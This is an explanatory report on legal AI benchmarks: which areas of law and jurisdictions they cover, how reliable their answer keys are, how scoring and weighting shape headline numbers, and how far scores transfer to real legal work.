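# What legal benchmark scores say about AI systems: areas of law covered, reliable answer keys, and transfer to legal work

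## What legal benchmarks are and what their scores are taken to show

A legal benchmark is a set of law questions or legal tasks, with answers or a marking scheme, that researchers and companies use to measure AI systems. These are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to write replies to requests. Universities, AI companies and firms that sell software to lawyers publish legal benchmarks. The scores appear in research papers, on public leaderboards and in marketing. For example, OpenAI based the headline *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) on a first place in one benchmark and strong results in two others.

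*Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure, which is the same in law as in any other field. Each item, meaning one question or task, pairs an input with the output the benchmark's makers want. An engineer feeds the inputs to the model, compares its replies with the desired outputs and summarizes the comparison as a number. The answers that a benchmark counts as correct make up its answer key, and the answer for a single item is called "the key". A model whose replies match the key on 880 of 1,000 items has an accuracy of 88%.

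### The law behind the questions

Lawyers work from sources such as statutes (laws passed by a legislature), regulations (rules a government agency issues under powers granted by statute) and case law (past court decisions). In the United States and other common-law countries, a higher court's decision binds the courts below it, while continental systems such as Switzerland's treat precedent differently. The jurisdiction is the country, state or court system whose law applies.

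A sample question from *Legal Research Bench* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, shows how these fit together. A Virginia haulage firm picks out two refrigerated trailers, and a finance company buys them and leases them to the firm. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before honouring its warranty. The question is whether the firm can stop paying rent. Under a section of the Virginia Code it can't, because in a business lease of this kind the promise to pay becomes irrevocable once the customer accepts the goods. One model supported that answer with a 2011 Iowa decision on the same uniform wording. Iowa courts have no authority over Virginia's, so a Virginia judge could find the decision persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

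The right answer to a legal question can depend on place and date. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on the American rules that let bankrupt people keep some of their property. Every state has its own list of protected property, and which state's list applies depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing. A debtor may choose the federal list instead, unless the state forbids it. One of the paper's examples is a limit of $4,450 for a motor vehicle, which was the federal figure until an inflation adjustment raised it to $5,025 on April 1, 2025. A question about a bankrupt person's car that names neither a state nor a date therefore has no single right answer, and an answer key that was correct in 2024 can become wrong when the law changes.

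Some legal questions have no settled answer even when the jurisdiction and date are specified. Statutes contain standards such as "reasonably necessary", which judges apply case by case, and courts in different places sometimes interpret the same words differently. Guha and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a claim will succeed. Frivolous claims and obvious winners are easy to predict, but equally competent lawyers can disagree for good reasons about the claims in between. When they do, a benchmark has no firm answer to grade against.

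### How different tasks are scored

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, since a program only has to check whether the model picked the right letter. The best-known example is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a general-knowledge test that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Three of its 57 subjects are in law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and a score of 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

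In a classification task, the model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, for instance by deciding whether a contract clause limits liability. A program can also mark these answers, but accuracy can overstate the model's ability. If 90 of 100 clauses belong to one category, a model that always names that category scores 90% without being able to tell the categories apart. Careful researchers therefore score each category separately and average the results.

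Open-ended tasks require written answers, which are much closer to what lawyers produce but much harder to mark. *LEXam* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of open-ended and multiple-choice exam questions from the University of Zurich's law faculty. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which reuses the English part, describes the reference answers to the open questions as full answers written by an expert, but without step-by-step reasoning. A program can't mark answers by looking for identical wording, because two correct answers may share hardly a sentence. Someone has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and Guha and colleagues note that lawyers can charge upwards of $1,000 an hour.

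So most developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Guha and colleagues warn that such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own underlying model. They also ask whether a model that struggles with legal questions can be trusted to mark them. In their account, the same costs explain why most legal benchmarks have stuck to multiple choice and classification, formats that leave out much of legal reasoning, which consists of finding the relevant principle and applying it to the facts.

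Many newer benchmarks give the judge a rubric, a list of points that an answer must contain, each marked met or not met. The results can then be reported as a partial-credit score, which is the average share of points met, or an all-pass score, which is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every point. An answer that meets nine points out of ten earns 90% under partial credit and zero under all-pass. Vals AI prefers all-pass, arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may read as sound while omitting something critical.

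All-pass scores, which count a task as passed only if the answer meets every rubric point, depend heavily on the length of the rubric. If a model meets each point 95% of the time and its misses fall at random, it will pass about 60% of tasks with ten-point rubrics but only about 5% of tasks with 57-point rubrics, even though it is equally good at both. All-pass scores from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

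Rubrics of 57 points are used for agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a folder of files before it hands in a result. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a typical task. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, modeled its benchmark on the way a partner delegates to a junior lawyer. The agent gets a short instruction and a folder of deal documents for a fictional $458 million takeover. It must find which contracts contain clauses that a change of owner would trigger, then write a memo for the deal team. The rubric's 57 criteria cover nine legal issues that the benchmark's makers planted in the documents.

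### The main benchmarks and their top scores

The table compares six of the main benchmarks. Guha's group assembled LegalBench from the contributions of many legal experts, and Fei and colleagues released LawBench, a test of Chinese law, in 2023. The scores come from three Vals AI leaderboards updated in October and November 2026: *LegalBench* (2026), the Legal Research Bench page, and *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run of Harvey's benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. MMLU's law subjects, LawBench and LEXam have no scores of similar date.

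| Benchmark | Law | Task type | Size | Source of the answers | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, law subjects | Mostly US, some international | Multiple choice | About 1,760 test items | Exam and practice questions from the web | – |
| LegalBench | Mostly US | Mainly classification and short answers | Over 160 tasks | Legal experts; older datasets | 88.56% accuracy, October 1, 2026 |
| LawBench | China | Multiple choice, classification, extraction, short texts | 20 tasks, 10,000 items | Older legal datasets and exam questions | – |
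| LEXam | Swiss, European, international | Open-ended and multiple choice | 7,537 questions from 340 exams | University law exams | – |
| Legal Research Bench | US | Agent research with a written answer | 413 questions, 208 of them in the private test set | Practising lawyers | 55.77% all-pass, November 5, 2026 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | US in the published example | Agent work on files | 1,250 public tasks, over 75,000 criteria | Expert-written rubrics | 27.08% all-pass on the private tasks, November 19, 2026 |

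Patent, trademark and copyright law have specialised benchmarks of their own, which fall outside the scope here.

The last column is puzzling because the best models get about 88% on LegalBench but about 56% on Legal Research Bench. The gap persists when the same model takes both benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, which leads Vals AI's LegalBench table, passes 49.52% of the research questions. Gemini 3 Flash scores 86.86% on LegalBench, less than two points behind Claude Fable 5, but passes only 18.27% of the research questions. LegalBench scores barely reflect this difference in the models' legal research performance.

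Part of the gap between 88% on LegalBench and 56% on Legal Research Bench comes from how the two are scored, so the figures should not be read as the share of the law that models know for each purpose. LegalBench's figure is an accuracy, while Legal Research Bench passes an answer only if it meets every point in a rubric, and the rubrics average a little over nine points. A model that met 94% of points, with its misses scattered at random, would pass about 56% of such questions.

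Misses on Harvey's benchmark evidently cluster in certain tasks. By Vals AI's count, the leading model meets 96.3% of the criteria and passes 27.08% of the tasks. If the private rubrics are about as long as the public ones, which average 60 criteria, randomly scattered misses at that rate would let the model pass only about 10% of tasks. Similar clustering on Legal Research Bench would put the leader's rate per point somewhat below 94%.

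The two benchmarks also differ in their risk of contamination and in the tools they allow. LegalBench has been on the open web since 2023, so models may well have seen its items in training. This contamination inflates scores, because a model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Vals AI keeps its 208 test questions private to prevent this. However, agents on Legal Research Bench can search case law and the web, which should help them. The two headline numbers don't show how much of the gap each factor explains.

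Small differences between the top scores deserve little weight. The first-place score of 55.77% on 208 questions is 116 passes, and three models tie for second with 115.

### Three inferences from a score

A law firm reading a leaderboard wants to know whether a model is good at, say, employment law, whether its answers are legally correct, and whether it could take over some of the firm's work. The score alone isn't enough to answer any of these questions.

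One inference is from performance on a benchmark's items to performance in an area of law, such as family, criminal, immigration or contract law. It depends on coverage, meaning which areas, jurisdictions, dates and skills the items represent, and in what proportions. For example, OpenAI reports a first place in a launch evaluation spanning "24 areas of law". The evaluation is the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a stricter run of Harvey's private tasks by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI's model came first with a score of 20.8%. The benchmark has only five tasks in each area, so one task changes an area's score by 20 points, and the results show very little about any single area. A total score may be based on many items, but a family lawyer may still learn nothing from it if most of them concern contracts.

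Matching the key is evidence of legal knowledge only if the key agrees with the statutes, cases and practice that the item is meant to test. The key error rate is the share of items whose key fails this standard. Even a few errors can greatly distort scores under all-pass marking, where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy when it revised its private tasks in 2026. Until then, no answer could pass a task containing one of them.

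Benchmark makers can make an answer key more reliable by choosing carefully which law to test, but the benchmark then covers less law. Servantez and colleagues wanted objectively correct answers that a program could compute, so they left out exemptions that depend on standards like "reasonably necessary", dropped or wrote out cross-references to other statutes, and avoided rules based on a debtor's disability or profession. Their answers are very likely right as a result, but for a simpler version of bankruptcy law than the one a debtor's lawyer deals with. They say they did not set out to model the Bankruptcy Code perfectly. A high score on such items can't show how a model handles the vague provisions, where a client is likely to need a lawyer most.

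Buyers care most about the last inference, from the test to the work. It depends on transfer, the degree to which a score on test items predicts performance on real legal work. Transfer can fail even when coverage is good and the answer key is reliable, because a model may learn to pass the test in a way that doesn't help with other tasks. Guha and colleagues borrow an example from image recognition, where models learned to spot cows by the green pasture behind them and did worse once researchers changed the background. Similarly, if the right options on a legal multiple-choice test are regularly longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, a model could learn to pick them by those features.

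Even when a model passes a benchmark legitimately, the test may cover too little of a lawyer's work. Thomson Reuters (2026), a legal publisher that sells AI tools, argues that legal work rarely consists of finding one answer. A lawyer may have to read an unfamiliar complaint, identify the claims, research the law, weigh the defences and write a memo that suits the client. An answer can also name the right doctrine and still apply it wrongly. The argument holds even though the company has an interest in persuading buyers to look past public leaderboards.

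Grupen and colleagues respond by making the test resemble legal work. They started from real client matters, broke them into the tasks an associate would get, and present the results as a guide to which tasks a firm can delegate and which need close human involvement. This brings the test closer to practice, but the agent still works from a fixed folder of documents, whereas an associate who finds a gap in the file can call the client. It also makes marking harder, because a deal memo needs dozens of criteria that experts must get right and a judge must apply consistently, while a four-option question needs only one correct letter.

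## Which areas of law the questions come from

Counting a benchmark's questions in each area of law shows how much each area affects the average score. Anyone can do this before testing a model.

### What LegalBench contains

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks from 36 collections of legal text. More than half of the tasks come from just three of those collections, all of them made up of commercial contracts:

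- CUAD supplies 38 tasks. In each one the model decides whether a clause is of a certain type, for instance whether it gives one party the right to inspect the other's books.
- MAUD supplies 34 tasks, all multiple-choice questions about excerpts from merger agreements, the contracts by which one company buys another.
- ContractNLI supplies 14 tasks. The model decides whether an excerpt from a confidentiality agreement fits a statement, such as that the recipient may share the information with its employees.

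That makes 86 of the 162 tasks, or 53%, and counting the task names on LegalBench's *Task organization* page gives the same total. Another 26 tasks consist of reading other documents that businesses write: privacy policies, terms of service, an insurance policy, a loan clause and statements about supply chains. Together, the two groups make up 112 tasks, or 69%.

Questions on family, housing, employment and criminal law come almost entirely from Learned Hands, a set of 16 tasks built from posts on Reddit's legal advice forum. The model only has to decide whether a post raises a given kind of legal issue. In one example, a person on social services has to hand over 12 months of bank information and doesn't know why. The correct answer is that the post concerns public benefits. The model does not have to say whether the agency may demand the information, which is what the person needs to know.

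An average over the 162 tasks therefore mainly measures how well a model reads and sorts commercial clauses. The LegalBench paper acknowledges the skew toward contracts and American law, and Guha's group hoped later contributions would correct it. That doesn't appear to have happened, since the latest entry on LegalBench's news page is the release of version 1 in August 2023.

### Other benchmarks, other gaps

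*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes three law subjects in MMLU. International law covers topics like human rights and the law of the sea, and jurisprudence covers theories of what law is. Professional law covers torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), crime, contracts, property and evidence, which are all regularly tested on the American bar exam. One sample question is about a salesman who ignores a hermit's no-trespassing sign and is hurt by explosives buried in the driveway.

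MMLU's public test set has 1,534 questions in professional law, 121 in international law and 108 in jurisprudence, so 87% of its law questions are in professional law. An "MMLU law score" that pools the questions is therefore close to a score on bar-exam practice questions. Averaging the three subjects equally would instead give two thirds of the weight to international law and jurisprudence.

The Chinese benchmark *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) leans toward criminal law. At least five of its 20 tasks are criminal: predicting the charge, predicting the prison term with and without the relevant statute, calculating the sum involved in a crime, and picking out names and objects in theft cases. A sixth task, predicting which article of the law applies, reuses the data behind the charge and sentencing tasks. One task is about marital disputes.

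Some jurisdictions hardly appear in legal benchmarks. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, cite a review of 41 legal benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026. Only six came from Latin America, all covered Brazil, and none was a dedicated Spanish-language set of legal questions, although the region has eighteen Spanish-speaking civil-law countries. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, find that benchmarks cover human rights and public international law thinly compared with private and domestic law. Their own pilot deals only with the right to water.

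### Why contracts and criminal judgments dominate

Benchmark builders mostly use public texts that are already labelled, because new labels are expensive. *CUAD* contains over 13,000 annotations by dozens of legal experts, and its makers estimated that labelling about 500 contracts would have cost $2 million. Guha's group later turned it into 38 tasks by writing a yes-or-no question for each clause type. Nobody had published a comparable set for custody disputes or evictions.

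Commercial value also affects which documents get labelled. The LegalBench paper attributes its skew to how common contracts, terms of service and disclosures are, and to their immediate commercial value. Confidentiality adds to the skew, since listed American companies must file their important contracts publicly, while a family lawyer's files are private. Many court documents are also hard to get because some exist only on paper or require a special request.

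In China, the readily available material was published criminal judgments, which already state the charge, the statute and the sentence and so come with their own labels. The 2018 round of CAIL, an annual Chinese competition in legal AI, used these judgments, and nine of LawBench's 20 tasks reuse CAIL data. *LAiW* (2023), another Chinese benchmark, also draws mainly on past CAIL data and popular open datasets, so a model's results on LAiW and LawBench are less independent than they appear.

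Exam-based benchmarks take their mix of subjects from the courses law schools teach. The open questions in *LEXam*'s development set include some from courses in legal sociology, ancient legal history and international finance law. This mix suits a law faculty, but it was not designed to match the problems clients bring.

Builders can avoid most of this imbalance by writing their own questions. Manrique's group collected 1,042 items from law students and its own legal team, across ten areas of Colombian law. The largest area, constitutional law, has 134 items, family law has 93, and the smallest, a mixture of competition, consumer and other market rules, has 72. Coverage is less balanced in the format closest to a client's question, open-ended problems that call for a full legal analysis. Only 55 items are of this kind, and just two of those concern family law.

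### What researchers choose to measure

Academic studies are spread more evenly over the law than LegalBench is. In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers on language models in law, published from March 2023 on, and counted 46 legal domains. Contract law led with 10%, followed by criminal law with 9.2%, and about 11% of the papers named no particular domain. This is compatible with LegalBench's skew because the review counts each paper once, however few people use its test, while buyers see LegalBench's mix whenever a leaderboard reports its scores.

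The papers were narrower in their tasks and metrics. About 44% dealt with analysing legal texts, 31% with answering legal questions and 17% with predicting judgments, and drafting came fourth. Nearly all the papers on predicting judgments (96%) treated the task as classification, typically guilty or not guilty, and only a quarter also tested the reasoning. Papers on contract review usually tested sorting clauses and extracting names and dates, which Kelsall's group considers far short of the analysis a lawyer needs.

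About 81% of the papers used numerical metrics, while 36% had people assess the quality of the output. The most common metric, used in 41% of papers, was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are flagged). F1 suits classification tasks but works poorly for free text, because a program must first turn each reply into a label. The review cites a 2024 study by Hamdani and colleagues in which a model's precision was 35% when the program required identical wording and 81% when it accepted close matches. A gap that large could outweigh any difference between areas of law.

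Kelsall's group searched only one database, in English, with a handful of phrases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the preference for classification is strong enough to hold despite these limits.

### The weights behind an average

Every overall score contains a decision about how much each area of law counts, even when nobody made it deliberately. If *s_d* is a model's score in area *d* and *w_d* is the weight of that area, the overall score is

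S = Σ w_d · s_d

where the weights add up to 1. Moving some weight from one area to another changes S by the amount moved times the difference between the two scores. If a model does equally well everywhere, the weights are irrelevant. But models do differ by area, and shifting 40% of the weight between two areas whose scores are ten points apart moves S by four points. That is more than twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on Vals AI's LegalBench table.

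The easiest choice is to weight every item equally, so that an area's weight is its share of the items. Another is to weight every task equally. The table shows how much the choice changes each area's weight in LegalBench, using the item counts published in 2023.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share of tasks | Items | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD, MAUD and ContractNLI | 86 | 53% | about 25,000 | 27% |
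| Privacy policies | 11 | 7% | about 24,000 | 26% |
| Legal advice forum posts | 16 | 10% | about 11,200 | 12% |
| Citizenship rules of various countries | 1 | 1% | 9,310 | 10% |
| Supply-chain disclosures | 10 | 6% | about 3,900 | 4% |
| Everything else | 38 | 23% | about 17,900 | 20% |

Weighting every item equally uses all the data and keeps the random error small, but it gives the largest tasks the most influence on the overall score. A single task on privacy policies has 10,931 items, so it would count for about 12% of the total, nearly as much as all the forum posts together.

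Weighting every task equally stops one huge file from dominating, but it makes the result depend on how the builder divided the data into tasks. CUAD became 38 tasks because Guha's group asked about each clause type separately, but they put several types of unfair clauses in online terms of service into a single task. If they had also made each of the three contract collections a single task, LegalBench would have 79 tasks and those collections would supply 3 of them, or 4% instead of 53%, with the same underlying contracts. Equal weight per task seems to me the weakest of the common choices, though it is probably the one most readers of a LegalBench average have in mind.

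The same weighting problem arises when researchers pool several benchmarks. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models*, LegalBench supplies 21,167 of the 51,951 test items (41%) but counts for a sixth of the average, because the study weights its six datasets equally.

Giving each area equal weight, as Harvey's private set does, keeps small areas from having almost no effect on the total, but the weights then depend on how someone divides the areas. Splitting the Colombian "markets" category into competition, consumer and data protection law would raise its weight from 10% (one area in ten) to 25% (three in twelve). Equal weighting also makes the total depend more on chance when some areas have few questions. The LegalBench paper assigns 58 tasks to contracts, 58 to corporate law, 8 to civil procedure and 1 to evidence. If those four areas counted equally, 100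 questions about hearsay would determine a quarter of the score. A model that would get 85% of such questions right in the long run could easily score between 78% and 92% on a hundred of them, which would move the overall score by almost two points either way.

### Lawyers' work or people's problems

None of these weightings is based on how someone wants to use the model. A law firm could weight areas of law by its own time records. If it spends 60% of its hours on mergers, a score that leans heavily on merger agreements suits that firm, and LegalBench's skew does no harm. Across the profession, though, lawyers spend their hours on clients who can pay. Weights based on those hours would give very little weight to the legal problems of tenants who never hire a lawyer, and people without lawyers are the most likely to ask a chatbot instead.

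For them, it is better to weight the questions by how common each legal problem is among the public. The best source would be a household survey that asks a random sample of people about their legal problems, including those they did nothing about. Court caseloads are easier to obtain but count only disputes that somebody files. They miss the tenant who moves out after a threatening letter, and they contain many cases from debt collectors, who sue in bulk.

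Forum posts are a weaker source than either, but LegalBench includes them in its 16 Learned Hands tasks, which hold about 11,200 examples. The table compares the distribution of these examples with those of three benchmarks.

| Area | Forum examples | LegalBench, by task | LawBench, by task | Colombian benchmark, by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 40% | 0.6% | no separate task | no separate area |
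| Family, divorce and domestic violence | 23% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Employment | 6% | 0.6% | no separate task | 8% |
| Crime | 6% | 0.6% | at least 25% | 12% |
| Business and commercial contracts | 2% | at least 53% | no separate task | 10% |

The forum column is a rough measure. The forum's users go online for free advice, mostly about American law. One post can count under several headings, and each task mixes posts that raise the issue with posts that don't. The true share of housing problems could be half or less of what the table shows. Even then, it would be more than thirty times housing's share of LegalBench's tasks, which only test whether a model recognises a housing problem.

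Immigration makes up about 1% of the forum examples, but a wrong answer there can end in deportation, while a wrong answer about a deposit costs a few hundred dollars. Anyone building weights for the public should probably multiply how often a problem occurs by how much harm a mistake does, which requires judgments that no survey can supply.

Weighting cannot correct for an area with no items, because there is no score to weight and the area drops out of S without any indication. A reader can put 40% on housing only if the benchmark has enough real housing questions. The most useful thing a publisher can do is report each area's score and number of items, so that readers can apply their own weights and see which areas have too few items to weight.

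### Whether skills matter more than subjects

A defender of LegalBench could object to counting questions by area of law, because finding an exception in a merger agreement takes the same careful reading as finding one in a lease, and a model that can do one can probably do the other. Guha's group had a similar rationale for organising LegalBench by type of reasoning. Several of its tasks also supply the legal rule. In one, the model must say whether a contract for the sale of a bicycle falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commerce that American states have adopted, or under judge-made contract law. The instructions explain that the Code governs movable goods, so the model has to apply a rule it has just read.

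The reply is partly right, and it is the best argument for testing on contracts when contracts are what's available. But the forum tasks, which test the same skill on different subjects, are evidence against it. Although the tasks share a question format and a source, GPT-4 scored 70.6% on spotting torts and over 95% on immigration, traffic and estates. Some of that gap may come from torts being a vaguer category, but that vagueness is also a feature of the subject.

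LegalBench's tasks are also unevenly divided among legal skills. In the paper's task list, 118 tasks test the interpretation of a text, 17 test issue-spotting, 12 test conclusions under a rule, 10 test the understanding of legal argument, and only 5 test whether a model remembers the law. When the paper's 2023 averages for each skill are weighted by number of tasks, GPT-3.5 leads Claude-1 by 70.6% to 67.1%. When the five skills are weighted equally, Claude-1 leads by 66.3% to 64.9%. Both models are obsolete, but the choice of weighting can change the ranking of newer models in the same way.

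Reading a contract clause is often the easy part of the job. One CUAD task is to recognise a non-compete clause, which bars someone from working for or setting up a rival. An employee who has signed one can usually see what it says but needs to know whether it binds them, which depends on the law of their state.

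## Scores broken down by area of law, jurisdiction and date

Vals AI publishes a separate score for each area of law in Legal Research Bench, which readers need if they want to apply their own weights. Fifteen practising American lawyers, with 15 years' experience on average, wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. They invented new fact patterns so that models couldn't rely on memory, and kept a question only if other lawyers could agree on the answer. If the law might change, the question includes a date, and the agent has to answer as of that date. To pass, an answer must cite genuine sources and meet every rubric point. An LLM judge marks the answers, and Vals AI first compared its marking with lawyers' grades.

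The 208 test questions have 294 area labels because one question can belong to several areas. The four largest areas account for 204 of those labels, or about 70%.

| Area | Test questions | Mean pass rate of 91 models | Best model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8% | 80.0% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9% | 69.7% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7% | 62.8% |
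| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Criminal | 57 | 27.8% | 59.6% |
| Immigration | 11 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Family | 22 | 15.9% | 45.5% |

Housing and employment have no category of their own, so a tenants' advice service can't build a suitable average from this table.

### What a low area score means

The health average is three times the family average. Both averages are less precise than they look, because all 91 models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. In the benchmark's paper, Vals AI puts the correlation between models' results on the same question at 0.40, where 0 would mean the results are unrelated and 1 would mean all the models pass or fail together. At that correlation, the 2,002 answers that 91 models gave to 22 family questions hold about as much information as 54 independent answers.

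The standard error is about 5 points for the family average and about 6 points for health. It is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. The 33-point gap between the two areas is therefore far too large to be luck. The five areas between 26% and 31% are too close together to rank.

Even a real gap between areas may reflect the questions more than the models' knowledge. Vals AI found that pass rates fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer rubric points to 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more. An area whose lawyers wrote longer rubrics would therefore look harder. Without lawyers' scores on the same questions, readers cannot tell whether models are weak at family law or the family law questions are hard for everybody. Comparing two models in the same area is more reliable because both answer the same questions.

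The type of law probably matters too. American family law is mostly state law, and each state has its own statutes and decisions, while health and administrative law rely heavily on federal regulations that agencies publish in one place. Vals AI's figures by type of question fit this explanation. On average, fourteen models, most of them from the first half of 2026, passed 37.8% of the questions about regulatory frameworks, 26.4% of those about interpreting statutes, 25.5% of those about applying rules from case law, and 28.4% of all questions.

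The fourteen models did worst on questions that require reconciling several authorities, for instance because courts disagree or two bodies of law apply to the same facts. They passed 20.7% of these. In the paper, which covers thirteen models and all 413 questions, every model did worse on reconciliation questions than on the rest. Rubric length doesn't explain the gap, because reconciliation questions have slightly fewer rubric points on average (9.0 against 9.5). After Vals AI adjusted for rubric length, number of sources and area of law, the odds of passing were still about a third lower, though the plausible range runs from half the odds to almost no difference.

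The result for questions on temporal validity, which depend on whether a rule is still good law or how it developed, was 27.3%, close to the average of 28.4%. Taken alone, this would suggest that changes in the law are not much of a problem for AI systems.

### How a different mix changes the ranking

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beats GLM Legal on Legal Research Bench by 48.1% to 41.8%, or 100 passes to 87. Its lead comes mainly from administrative, business and health law. It costs $21.61 a question to run, against $0.05 for GLM Legal. The table weights Vals AI's area scores for a hypothetical legal aid office that spends 60% of its time on family law, 20% on immigration and 20% on criminal defence.

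| Area | Weight | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 60% | 14% (3 of 22) | 41% (9 of 22) |
| Immigration | 20% | 45% (5 of 11) | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Criminal | 20% | 44% (25 of 57) | 35% (20 of 57) |
| Weighted score | | 26% | 39% |

The ranking reverses, and GLM Legal now leads GPT-5.6 Sol by more than it originally trailed. The evidence for recommending GLM Legal to the office is thin, even though buying it would save a lot of money. Its lead depends almost entirely on six family law questions, since GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead in both of the other areas.

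If the two models' results were independent, the 13-point gap would have a standard error of about 9 points. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise. If their results correlate at 0.40, the standard error is about 7 points and the plausible range for the true gap is roughly −1 to 26 points. GLM Legal is probably better for this office, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

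The family result on its own is no firmer. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions on which their results differ help show which is better. If GLM Legal's nine passes include all three of GPT-5.6 Sol's, GLM Legal alone passes six questions and GPT-5.6 Sol alone passes none. A split at least that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time between equally good models. If the passes don't overlap, the split is 9 to 3, and one at least that lopsided would occur about 15% of the time. The published scores don't include results for each question, so the probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

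Those percentages also assume that someone chose the two models before looking at the scores, but this pair serves as an example because its ranking reverses. Ninety-one models form 4,095 pairs, and anyone who searches that many will find striking reversals that are partly luck.

Results from the wider field support this suspicion. The 41 models with the best overall scores passed an average of 5.7 family questions out of 22, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 questions. If all 41 were equally good at family law and their luck were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.1. Luck should produce slightly less variation than that because the models share the same questions. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but 22 questions are too few to show which ones.

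### How many questions an area needs

The number of questions needed for a reliable comparison depends on how often two models disagree and how far apart they really are. Let *u* be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models passes, and *g* the true gap between their pass rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about

n = 7.85 · (u − g²) / g²

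questions. Vals AI compared each model in the paper with the next one down its ranking, and the two disagreed on 12% to 27% of questions, with a median of 22%. At 22%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 165 questions, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 680. Larger gaps are much easier to detect. Two models that differ by 20 points and disagree on 30% of questions need only about 50.

None of the eight areas has as many as 165 questions in the test set. Administrative law, the largest, has 66, and family law has 22, enough to reliably detect only gaps of around 30 points. Even using all 413 questions, Vals AI found a significant difference in only two of the twelve neighbouring pairs in the paper's ranking.

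Covering all eight areas with 165 questions each would take up to 1,320 questions, or about 5,300 hours of lawyers' time at four hours a question, though counting some questions towards several areas would reduce that. This workload explains much of why broad benchmarks base their area scores on few questions. A buyer interested in one area will learn more from a benchmark devoted to it, but can still use a broad benchmark's area scores to rule out models that do very badly.

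### Immigration law and recent rules

Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 immigration questions, compared with 11 in Legal Research Bench's test set. Vals AI built it with the Talent Mobility Fund, a philanthropic program. Experts wrote the questions for seven types of people who might ask them, including employers and university advisers.

Models rank differently in immigration law on Legal Research Bench and Immigration Bench, which has more immigration questions. On Legal Research Bench, Muse Spark 1.2 and Grok 4.6 tie for first in this area, each passing six of 11 questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 passes four. On Immigration Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first and the other two rank 14th and 15th of 25. The benchmarks also differ in format and scoring, but a ranking based on only 11 questions is probably unreliable.

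Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.4% on Immigration Bench with partial credit, but it met every rubric point on only 26.3% of questions (about 69 of 262). For users in the most precarious positions, such as people with temporary protection from deportation, even the best model met only 63.9% of rubric points. All 25 models explained general rules better than they applied them to the person asking. Some models asked the user more questions, as a lawyer would, and earned credit for finding facts, but this did not improve their legal guidance.

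Models scored by far the lowest on recent law, meeting 7.3% of the rubric points on rules from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64.0% for established law. Pooling the 25 models' answers narrows the other gaps, since together they met about 93% of all points. On the recent rules, the pooled answers still met only about 29%, so switching to another model wouldn't help much.

An average score therefore depends on how much recent law a benchmark contains, as well as on its mix of areas. If a share *r* of the rubric points concerns rules from 2025 and 2026, the two averages give a score of about 64.0 − 56.7*r*. The same models would score 58% with a tenth of the points on recent rules and 36% with half. A benchmark from 2023 has no items on these rules, and some of its answer keys may also be out of date.

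Web search helped, but even with it the best model met only 43.1% of the points on recent rules. Scores improved most on employers' questions, by an average of 10.4 points, and next on university advisers' questions, by 6.0. Without search, no model was able to identify, for example, a March 2026 change in how the immigration authorities enforce the rules on I-9 forms, which employers use to check that new staff may work in the United States.

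These results mostly do not conflict with the mild effect of temporal validity on Legal Research Bench, because the benchmarks measure different things. Vals AI applies the temporal label to questions about whether a precedent still holds and how a doctrine developed over time. If a higher court overruled a decision years ago, many later cases and commentaries usually discuss it, and a model may have seen them in training and can certainly find them. A policy from last spring is probably missing from the training data and may exist only as a short agency memo.

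The tools also differ. Agents on Legal Research Bench depend heavily on search tools. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7% without any tools. The 7.3% on recent immigration rules was scored without search, so the fairer comparison is with the 43.1% that the best model reached with search. The dates in Legal Research Bench's questions also help, because agents can tell from them that the law may have changed. People seldom include a date when they ask a chatbot a question.

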